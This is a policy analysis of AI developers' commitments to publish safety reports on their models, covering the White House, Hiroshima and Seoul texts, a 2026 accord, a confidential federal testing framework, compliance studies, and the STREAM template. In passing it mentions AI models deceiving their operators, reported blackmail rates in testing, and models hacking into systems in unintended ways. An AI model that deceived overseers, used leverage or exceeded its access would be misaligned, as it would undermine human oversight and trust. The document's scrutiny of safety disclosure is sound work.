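The commitment to publish has no deadline, so a report that comes out a month after the model still meets it. The document's opening statement of principles describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, which includes "making the results of those assessments public". A strict reader could infer that the results should be out by launch day, but that inference rests on the preamble, not the commitment itself.

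The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count, which matters now that a few laws require developers to publish. At least one signatory seems to consider the commitments still in effect. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI lists "White House voluntary commitments", presumably these, among the measures frontier developers have already adopted.

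The G7 governments adopted most of this list in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It calls for transparency reports on all new significant releases, and adds human rights, security and privacy to the subjects they might cover. It also goes further than the American text by calling for companies to keep the reports up to date and write them clearly enough for users to understand.

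The White House list covers adversarial testing of a model's fitness for deployment, while the Hiroshima list covers tests of its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This small difference in wording could matter for candor. Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 fits the Hiroshima wording better, since Anthropic never released that version.

The Hiroshima code is weaker in other ways. It is guidance from governments to any organization that chooses to endorse it, and it does not list the companies that have. It introduces the contents of the reports with "for example", so a company could leave out any one of them. The next item in the code, on sharing information with other companies, governments and the public, adds that such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights. A cautious lawyer might apply that condition to the transparency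 reports too.

The G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organizations follow the code. The result is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary questionnaire launched in February 2025 in which organizations describe their own practices.

### Three passages from Seoul

The Seoul commitments are mostly about safety frameworks, the policies in which a company states which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This is the only deadline in the text, and a framework need not report how any particular model performed.

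AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Three passages are relevant to reports about models. One is in the introduction, where the signatories affirm their commitment to current best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

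The phrase comes word for word from the heading of the 2023 White House promise, and the list of best practices follows the eight White House commitments in the same order. But the Seoul text keeps only a version of the headings. It drops the promise of a report for every significant release, the four kinds of content, and the mention of fairness and bias that ended the original heading. A signatory could publish a page about its best-known model and claim to be reporting publicly. A company like xAI, which was not among the seven that made the White House commitments in July 2023, therefore promised much less about reporting than OpenAI or Google already had.

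In Paragraph VII, the signatories make a broader promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning the six preceding paragraphs on assessing risks, setting thresholds, reducing risks and assigning responsibility inside the company. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

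This exception is much wider than the one from 2023 because it covers commercial harm. The company must weigh that harm against the benefit to society, and on a fair reading a serious adverse finding would rarely qualify for the exception, since the public usually gains most from hearing about the worst results. But the text does not define sensitive commercial information, and the company does the weighing. A developer worried about headlines like those of May 2025 could persuade itself that a blackmail rate was commercially sensitive.

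Under paragraph VII, signatories should still share the details they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". This could be a basis for third-party attestation, in which an outside body states publicly that it has seen what the developer withheld. But the Seoul text does not require anyone to tell the public that the sharing took place.

In paragraph VIII the signatories promise to explain "how, if at all," outside actors such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether the signatories follow those frameworks. This is the closest the text comes to outside checking. The words "if at all" mean that a company can comply by explaining that no outsider takes part. That would still help buyers, who might otherwise assume that someone independent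 had checked.

The Seoul commitments never mention system cards or model cards, and they don't list what a report on a model should include. Companies do commit to assess a model's risks before deploying it (paragraph I), check whether it has crossed their own thresholds (paragraph II), and be open about both (paragraph VII). Read strictly, these provisions together suggest something like a system card, a public account of each frontier model's risk assessment. But the text doesn't rule out a company satisfying paragraph VII by describing its procedure once, in its framework.

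Signatories have a firmer duty to publish changes to their approach. They may change it over time, but they must explain the change and their reasons in a public update. A company that weakens its framework without saying so publicly breaks this promise, and an outsider with an old copy of the framework can prove it.

### Which models count

The commitments define an advanced model differently, and the definition can determine whether a company is committed to publishing a report at all. The White House text covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the models that a new one must surpass. If "current" means July 2023, the text covers nearly every model that a large developer releases in 2026. If it means the date of each release, the text covers only models more powerful than everything already on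 the market, and a developer that stays in second place never has to publish a report.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. GPT-4.1 is very likely more powerful than the GPT-4 of 2023, so OpenAI owed a report if the frontier is fixed at the date of the commitments, but not if it moves as models improve. The commitments name specific models, which favors a fixed date. But a fixed date would eventually cover small, cheap models that nobody considers dangerous, which the companies can hardly have intended.

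The Seoul definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model slightly weaker than the best one can fall outside it. Several of the 16 original signatories may never have built a model that meets this definition, in which case they promised very little about their own products.

The commitments also differ on when they apply to a model. The White House promise applies to public releases, so it arguably does not cover Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The Seoul commitments apply to development as well as deployment, so in principle they cover a model that a company uses only internally.

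### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, plus a page of signatures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories besides Trump were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

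Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
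3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord does not require companies to publish anything. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in the conservative Western Journal, quotes most of the text. The quoted passages mention the public once, as people whose trust the companies should build, and every report goes to the board. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website for law firms' articles, confirms that companies need not publish the audit reports. It adds that the accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

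Suppose a company's monitoring shows that a new model deceives its operators. The internal team confirms the finding, the auditor agrees that the monitoring worked, and the board committee insists on a fix. The company has then kept every promise in the accord without telling its customers anything. Reporting to the board is still useful, because directors can delay a release, and a system card does not guarantee that they have even read the results. It also exposes the company to little bad publicity, which may be part of the reason six rivals could agree on it.

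The accord gives no company a right to see another's reports, though the politicians who announced it described something more open. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies' leaders would be providing "oversight and transparency", and Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Even if the companies exchanged reports, the results might be hard to compare, because the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

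The Mondaq commentary reasonably defends the accord's brevity on the grounds that AI changes quickly and that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That explains why the accord does not specify tests, but not why it does not address publishing, since the main part of the 2023 White House promise took only two sentences and has needed no technical revision.

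The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices for their systems. They could use these meetings to agree on a common reporting template, within whatever limits antitrust law sets, but the accord doesn't commit them to discuss reporting. The seven companies made a similar promise in 2023, when they agreed to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed the accord.

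The signatories do not appear to have announced a joint standard by early November 2026. On 6 November, Fortune published *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the accord, subtitled "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but the question was still open.

The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments like the accord can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If that happens here, developers would be expected to have an outside auditor and a board committee, but not to publish a system card.

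The accord does not cancel the older promises about publishing, so they still matter. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI remain committed to publishing the reports they promised in 2023, unless regulation has replaced that commitment, and xAI remains committed to the looser wording agreed in Seoul.

### The confidential testing framework

The federal government has a separate arrangement for testing frontier models before release, whose terms are not public. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create it, and in early August the White House presented the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration had no plans to publish it.

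Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from the June order and unnamed sources. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither of the last two conditions was clearly defined. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the government may classify the tests it uses to decide.

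In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had given no indication of when it might release the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The framework appears to have remained confidential into November.

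The accord is public, but the audit reports it calls for are not. The testing framework's rules and results are both secret. But the framework provides for the government to examine a particular model before its release, which none of the four commitments secures. It also gives American companies a way to follow paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, by sharing with their home government what they cannot share with the public.

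The government makes no public statement about what it has seen, so the arrangement falls short of third-party attestation. If a developer writes in its system card that federal officials reviewed the model, readers cannot learn what standard the officials applied or whether the model met it. A developer whose review went badly can leave the review out of the card, and will look the same as one that never submitted its model.

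Critics of the secrecy disagree about much else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said in a post quoted by Nolan that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, who objects to the framework as burdensome, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no way to get it.

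There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. The White House has not published the definitions of a covered model or the names of the models reviewed, though doing so would not reveal any questions.

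## What the signatories have published

Most companies that promised to publish reports on their models have published something. They differ much more in how soon they publish and how much safety information they include than in whether they publish at all. The fullest check so far covers the White House commitments. Seven companies accepted these first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple brought the total to 16 by July 2024.

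### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 short excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

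A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, is a promise to publish, so a zero there comes closest to showing a broken promise.

The average company scored 53%. Watermarking had the highest average of any commitment, at 92%, but many companies earned those points only because they make no audio or images. Public reporting came second at 64%, followed by research on societal risks (55%) and information sharing (53%). Adversarial testing and work on society's greatest challenges both averaged 35%, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, at 17% or 23% (the paper gives both figures).

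| Company | All 30 questions | Public reporting (7 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 5 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 7 |
| Google | 77% | 6 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 5 |
| Amazon | 67% | 6 |
| Meta | 67% | 5 |
| IBM | 53% | 6 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 6 |
| Apple | 13% | 1 |

The last column matters most for a disclosure floor, and OpenAI does not lead it. OpenAI got no point for reporting limitations or appropriate uses, which is surprising because other companies copied its system cards. Yes-or-no scores depend heavily on where the scorers set the threshold for a yes.

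All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported their safety evaluations. Of those five, only Anthropic and OpenAI also got the point for reporting the adversarial testing behind a decision to deploy. Companies disclosed the least about the results most likely to embarrass them, as we would expect given the penalty for candor.

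The six highest scorers overall were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. All six scored above 66%, and no other company scored above 60%. The members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

This is weak evidence that joining the Forum improves a company's conduct. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign, and early signatories scored higher as a group (69%, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023). The one early signatory outside the Forum, Inflection, scored 37%, but one company is too few to separate the effect of joining from the effect of signing early. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the first seven suited the commitments better from the start. They also point out that some promises made little sense for companies that mostly don't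 develop models, yet every company was scored on the same 30 questions.

Seven companies also earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely because they were in the Forum. That question explains at most about three of the 34 percentage points between members and the other companies. The study scored each company only once, so it can't show whether Amazon's and Meta's scores changed after they joined in May 2024. Membership could plausibly have some effect, since the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary promises. The gap is narrower on public reporting, where members earned 81% of the available points and the others 54%. Two non-members, IBM and Nvidia, scored higher there than half of the members.

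Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the White House for not setting up any way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out, which left the companies to judge themselves. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Salesforce cited a reward program for finding security flaws without saying whether the program covered its AI systems. The researchers accepted neither argument. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside what it has done about each, though they did not vouch for the claims on it. They proposed that companies publish such a report six months after making a promise.

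### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Three months after the latest evidence in the study, Google released a model that led to the best-documented dispute so far over whether a signatory had kept its publishing commitments.

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone, under the label "Experimental". It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety testing. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini instead told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". The quotation comes from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a dated account by a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

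In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the missing card with what Google had promised the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. Google had not answered their questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google relabeled the model "Preview" and published a six-page card that did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller report once the final version was out. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers without naming them. The longer report appeared in late June, three months after the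 release, and according to PauseAI it did not name the testers either.

The dispute revived on 29 August, when PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, which has since gained three more signatures. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, accuses the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. It asks Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state which governments and outside bodies test each model, and when.

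Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company said the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders test its models, including Gemini 2.5. (The article dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.) In its reply, five months after the release, Google named one tester but gave no testing dates. It told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

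The lawmakers had a stronger case on outside testing than on lateness. The White House and Seoul texts set no deadline for these reports, so a card three weeks late did not break either outright. Even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. It says Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders in assessing risk. Google could have kept that promise by publishing one sentence, but it left journalists' direct questions unanswered for weeks.

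The commitments do not define a release, so it was unclear whether they covered models labelled "experimental". Google offered what PauseAI calls essentially the same model under two labels within a month, with a final version to follow. If the duty to publish begins only with the final version, the developer decides when it begins, and it never begins for a model that has no final version. According to a footnote to Google DeepMind's list of model cards, Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model.

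The lawmakers' definition would remove most of this room for argument, since anyone can see when a model opens to the public. A reasonable objection is that a developer may change an early version several times within weeks, so a thorough report on each one would soon be out of date. A disclosure floor could allow for this by requiring a short card on the first day and a full report with the final version. Google published those two documents in that order, but late.

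### Other late, thin and missing cards

OpenAI did much the same with Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online. It released the tool early in 2025 and, as Nolan and Kahn report, published the system card weeks later.

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because its own o3 and o4-mini had better benchmark results. The White House may have encouraged this reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that when the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope of the commitments to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. OpenAI, though, had signed the July version, which was based on the industry frontier. Under the September wording, a company that releases its strongest model first and a cheaper one afterward owes no report on the cheaper one, however many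 people use it.

Meta published a card for Llama 4 in April 2025, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's, and safety researchers criticized it too. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but Campsie and colleagues found that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with an extensive card, so Grok 4, released more than a year earlier, had no extensive card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated May 2026. That month the newsletter *Model Drop* claimed that Google had launched the model without a safety card and without classifying it under the "Preparedness Framework", which is OpenAI's framework. The card gives only the month, so it may have appeared some days after the launch. The question of a missing card does not arise for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had not released to the public when it brought out its next Flash update instead, according to The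 Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*.

The weakness of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card is that it sends readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model, for known limitations and acceptable uses. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card lists a few limitations, such as hallucinations and occasional slowness, and refers readers to the 3.5 card for more. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card repeats most of that text and refers readers to the 3.6 card. To find everything Google has disclosed about the limitations of 3.7 Flash, a reader has to go through four cards, back to the one for Gemini 3 Flash.

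Reusing a safety assessment can be sensible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the severe-risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable and Pro had not reached any of the company's critical thresholds. An outsider can assess this argument by comparing the two models. Referring readers to the limitations listed for an older and probably weaker model is harder to defend, because a more capable model may fail in new ways.

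Chinese developers disclose far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had trained a model to be safe. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

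The percentage may exaggerate the contrast with American companies. SemiAnalysis counted every release since 2021, which presumably includes many small models, and it published no comparable figure for the United States. Of the nine companies, only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was an original Seoul signatory, so its lack of disclosure is easier to criticize than DeepSeek's.

Companies have sometimes published documents after criticism, though it is hard to prove that the criticism prompted them. Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, but it had already called the card "forthcoming". The edit of 28 April is stronger evidence that criticism had an effect, because it added the subject that critics had said was missing. OpenAI opened its public hub of safety results a month after the complaints about GPT-4.1. Both companies published less than the critics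 wanted.

Law may be a stronger influence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

### What the indexes measure

Two regular surveys score developers on openness or safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine companies, with each expert covering the areas they knew.

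| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

All of the nine companies except Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Alibaba Cloud received the same grade as Z.ai and a higher one than xAI and Mistral, so signing does not reliably predict a company's grade. Z.ai still has not published a safety framework, which breaks the only Seoul commitment that had a date. The reviewers also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

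Much of the information-sharing grade depends on things other than system cards, such as publishing a model's standing instructions, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The risk-assessment grade is a closer measure of coverage, since it depends on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and whether outsiders examine the results. Three companies share its top grade, C+. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) identified the same three as the only ones of seven to report substantive tests for such capabilities. One reviewer that year complained that even their cards rarely explained how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure.

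The content of the frameworks has also changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's view that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Seoul signatories are allowed to do this if they publish the change and their reasons, so a company can meet its transparency commitment while promising less about safety.

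*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about the way they build their models and what happens after release. It was still the latest edition in October 2026. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from companies that had not been scored before, including xAI and Alibaba. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also reports steep drops for individual companies, such as Meta's from 60 to 31.

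Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM had the highest score, 95, and that xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest, 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all Forum members, were in the middle. The scores describe 2025 models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored xAI on Grok 3, OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, which the White House list of report contents does not mention, so a low score does not show that a developer broke its promises.

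The researchers concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 supports this conclusion, since a uniform penalty for openness should have deterred IBM as well. But the penalty may be smaller for IBM, which sells mainly to businesses and rarely makes headlines with a chatbot. The index does not show which explanation is right.

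### Which levels of the floor are met

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta now publish a document with most of their major models, and xAI appears to have joined them in August 2026. Publication, the lowest level, is close to an established habit among these five, but it is not yet reliable, given the delays of 2025 and because each company decides which releases count. Anthropic has the cleanest record. The Chinese developers do not meet this level. Microsoft and Amazon scored reasonably well on public reporting at the end of 2024, but their recent practice is harder to judge because the Future of Life Institute does not grade them.

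Three companies partly meet the second level, coverage. No agreed list of topics exists, but the companies' own lists overlap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards also cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so a coverage rule could start from those subjects. xAI would have to do more to comply, since the 2026 index found no data from it on AI research. Meta's D+ for risk assessment suggests that it would too.

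Nobody can show that any company meets the third level, candor. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published results that embarrassed them, which is evidence of good faith but does not show what they left out. The Future of Life Institute assumes companies' official reports are truthful because it cannot check them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the rules for publishing outside tests of OpenAI's models. Testers can publish findings on a released model without asking the company, but a confidentiality agreement covers what they learn before release, and they need approval to publish it. OpenAI includes excerpts or summaries of their findings in its system cards and has the final say over the content. If a tester publishes nothing, readers have only the system card. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, published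 its full report after OpenAI reviewed it, so readers could compare the two accounts.

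## Reporting templates and what they would require

A rule that every developer must report on biological weapons would change little at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already do so. But a company can report a test and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret the score, such as how many questions the test had or how human experts did on it. A reporting template turns a general promise of transparency into a list of such details, so that an outsider can check a system card for each one.

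### STREAM

The most thorough attempt at such a template for dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025. None of the eight authors works for a frontier developer. Two work at METR, two at SecureBio, which builds tests of models' biological knowledge, two at the research institute GovAI and one at Stanford, and one is independent. The 23 outside experts they consulted included people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society.

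Version 1 covers only benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out adversarial testing and uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a card must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which score would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability; a sample question |
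| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, how often graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the company tested, with which safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, who they were, how long they had |
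| Results interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion, how many days staff had to consider them, who disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers and three others only when a model does, so at most 23 criteria apply to a test with one kind of grading.

Each criterion has a minimum and a further part for full credit. For example, to meet the minimum on the criterion about what a score would show, the card must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability being tested. For full credit, it must also give the threshold, a reason for it, and whether the company set it before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary test on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks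 expert laboratory skill, while a higher score is weak evidence that it has some and calls for more testing.

For each criterion, a card earns one point for full credit, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They kept the half points to recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

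Everything must also be in one document. If a test's designers published the scores of human experts, a company that uses the test must repeat those scores in its own card. Google would get no credit for referring readers of one Flash card to the previous one.

The template is a three-page form that developers may use or adapt. They complete one part once for all their chemical and biological tests and the other part for each test. Much of it is half-written sentences, such as "was / was not registered prior to obtaining evaluation results" for the company's interpretation. A developer that chose its threshold after seeing the score must admit it, delete the sentence or lie, whereas in free prose it could much more easily avoid the subject.

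A developer can withhold details that would help an attacker, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards, without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the card includes a statement from that body. It can also black out parts of a sample question, such as the name of a virus. The exception is wide, since the standard is also not meant to force developers to disclose proprietary methods, but readers at least learn from the third-party attestation that someone outside the company has seen the missing material.

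STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A company could run a badly designed test, describe it completely and receive full marks. This is deliberate because the aim is to give outside experts enough detail to notice the bad design.

### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predate STREAM, so the scores reflect the companies' existing reporting habits, not their response to the standard. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed at the time, and other developers had published too little to score.

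Two analysts separately scored most of the tests against each criterion. Then all three researchers met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. They were short of time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only one analyst scored it before the group discussion. All three researchers had helped to write the STREAM standard. They concluded that some subjective judgment was unavoidable, even with a detailed scoring guide.

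| Card | Published in 2025 | Criteria the best-documented test met, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June | 5 of 19 |

These figures are for the best-documented test in each card. OpenAI's description of another test, a set of long-form questions about biological risk, met only 8 of 22 criteria.

Together, the cards met more of STREAM's criteria than any one card did. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in one of the cards met the minimum, and for eight of those at least one test earned full credit. Much of what STREAM requires was therefore already in at least one company's card. For instance, all three companies used versions of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google gave a margin of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. Each company could have improved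 its card by adding details that a competitor reported.

No card met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or specified what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's card, for example, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, a reader could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning an attack. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld some of this information for security or commercial reasons, or may not have thought to include it.

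Google left out expert scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it beat. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, so at least that comparison isn't like for like. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with its predecessors can hide how capable models have become, because every step looks small.

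The virology test also shows how much a test's format can matter. It presents problems in laboratory procedures, each with several possible answers. OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer, while SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify all the correct answers.

| Form of the virology test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's card) | 59% | 59% |
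| Identify every correct answer (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's card therefore showed no progress in virology between the two models, while o3 scored nine points higher in SecureBio's figures. This is probably because the easier form had stopped distinguishing between strong models. The two rows also use slightly different sets of questions, so scores can be compared only within a row.

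STREAM might not have prevented this. It requires developers to state a test's format and note any departure from the designer's recommended method. OpenAI stated the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card had appeared. A completed template would have told readers which format OpenAI used, but someone would still have had to run the test in the other format to learn what it would show.

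Three cards from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest when they did this work in late 2025, although McCaslin and colleagues had expected to revise it. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted STREAM since. A card that followed it would be easy to recognize because it would include a sample question for each test and the results that would have changed the company's mind.

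### Other templates

STREAM relies on developers to fill in another form. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, doubt that many will, because detailed checklists duplicate work and few evaluators have taken them up in the past. They instead built software that collects published results, combines them with descriptions of the benchmarks, and shows readers what is missing. (EvalCards, the similarly named 2025 proposal, is a reporting format without this machinery.)

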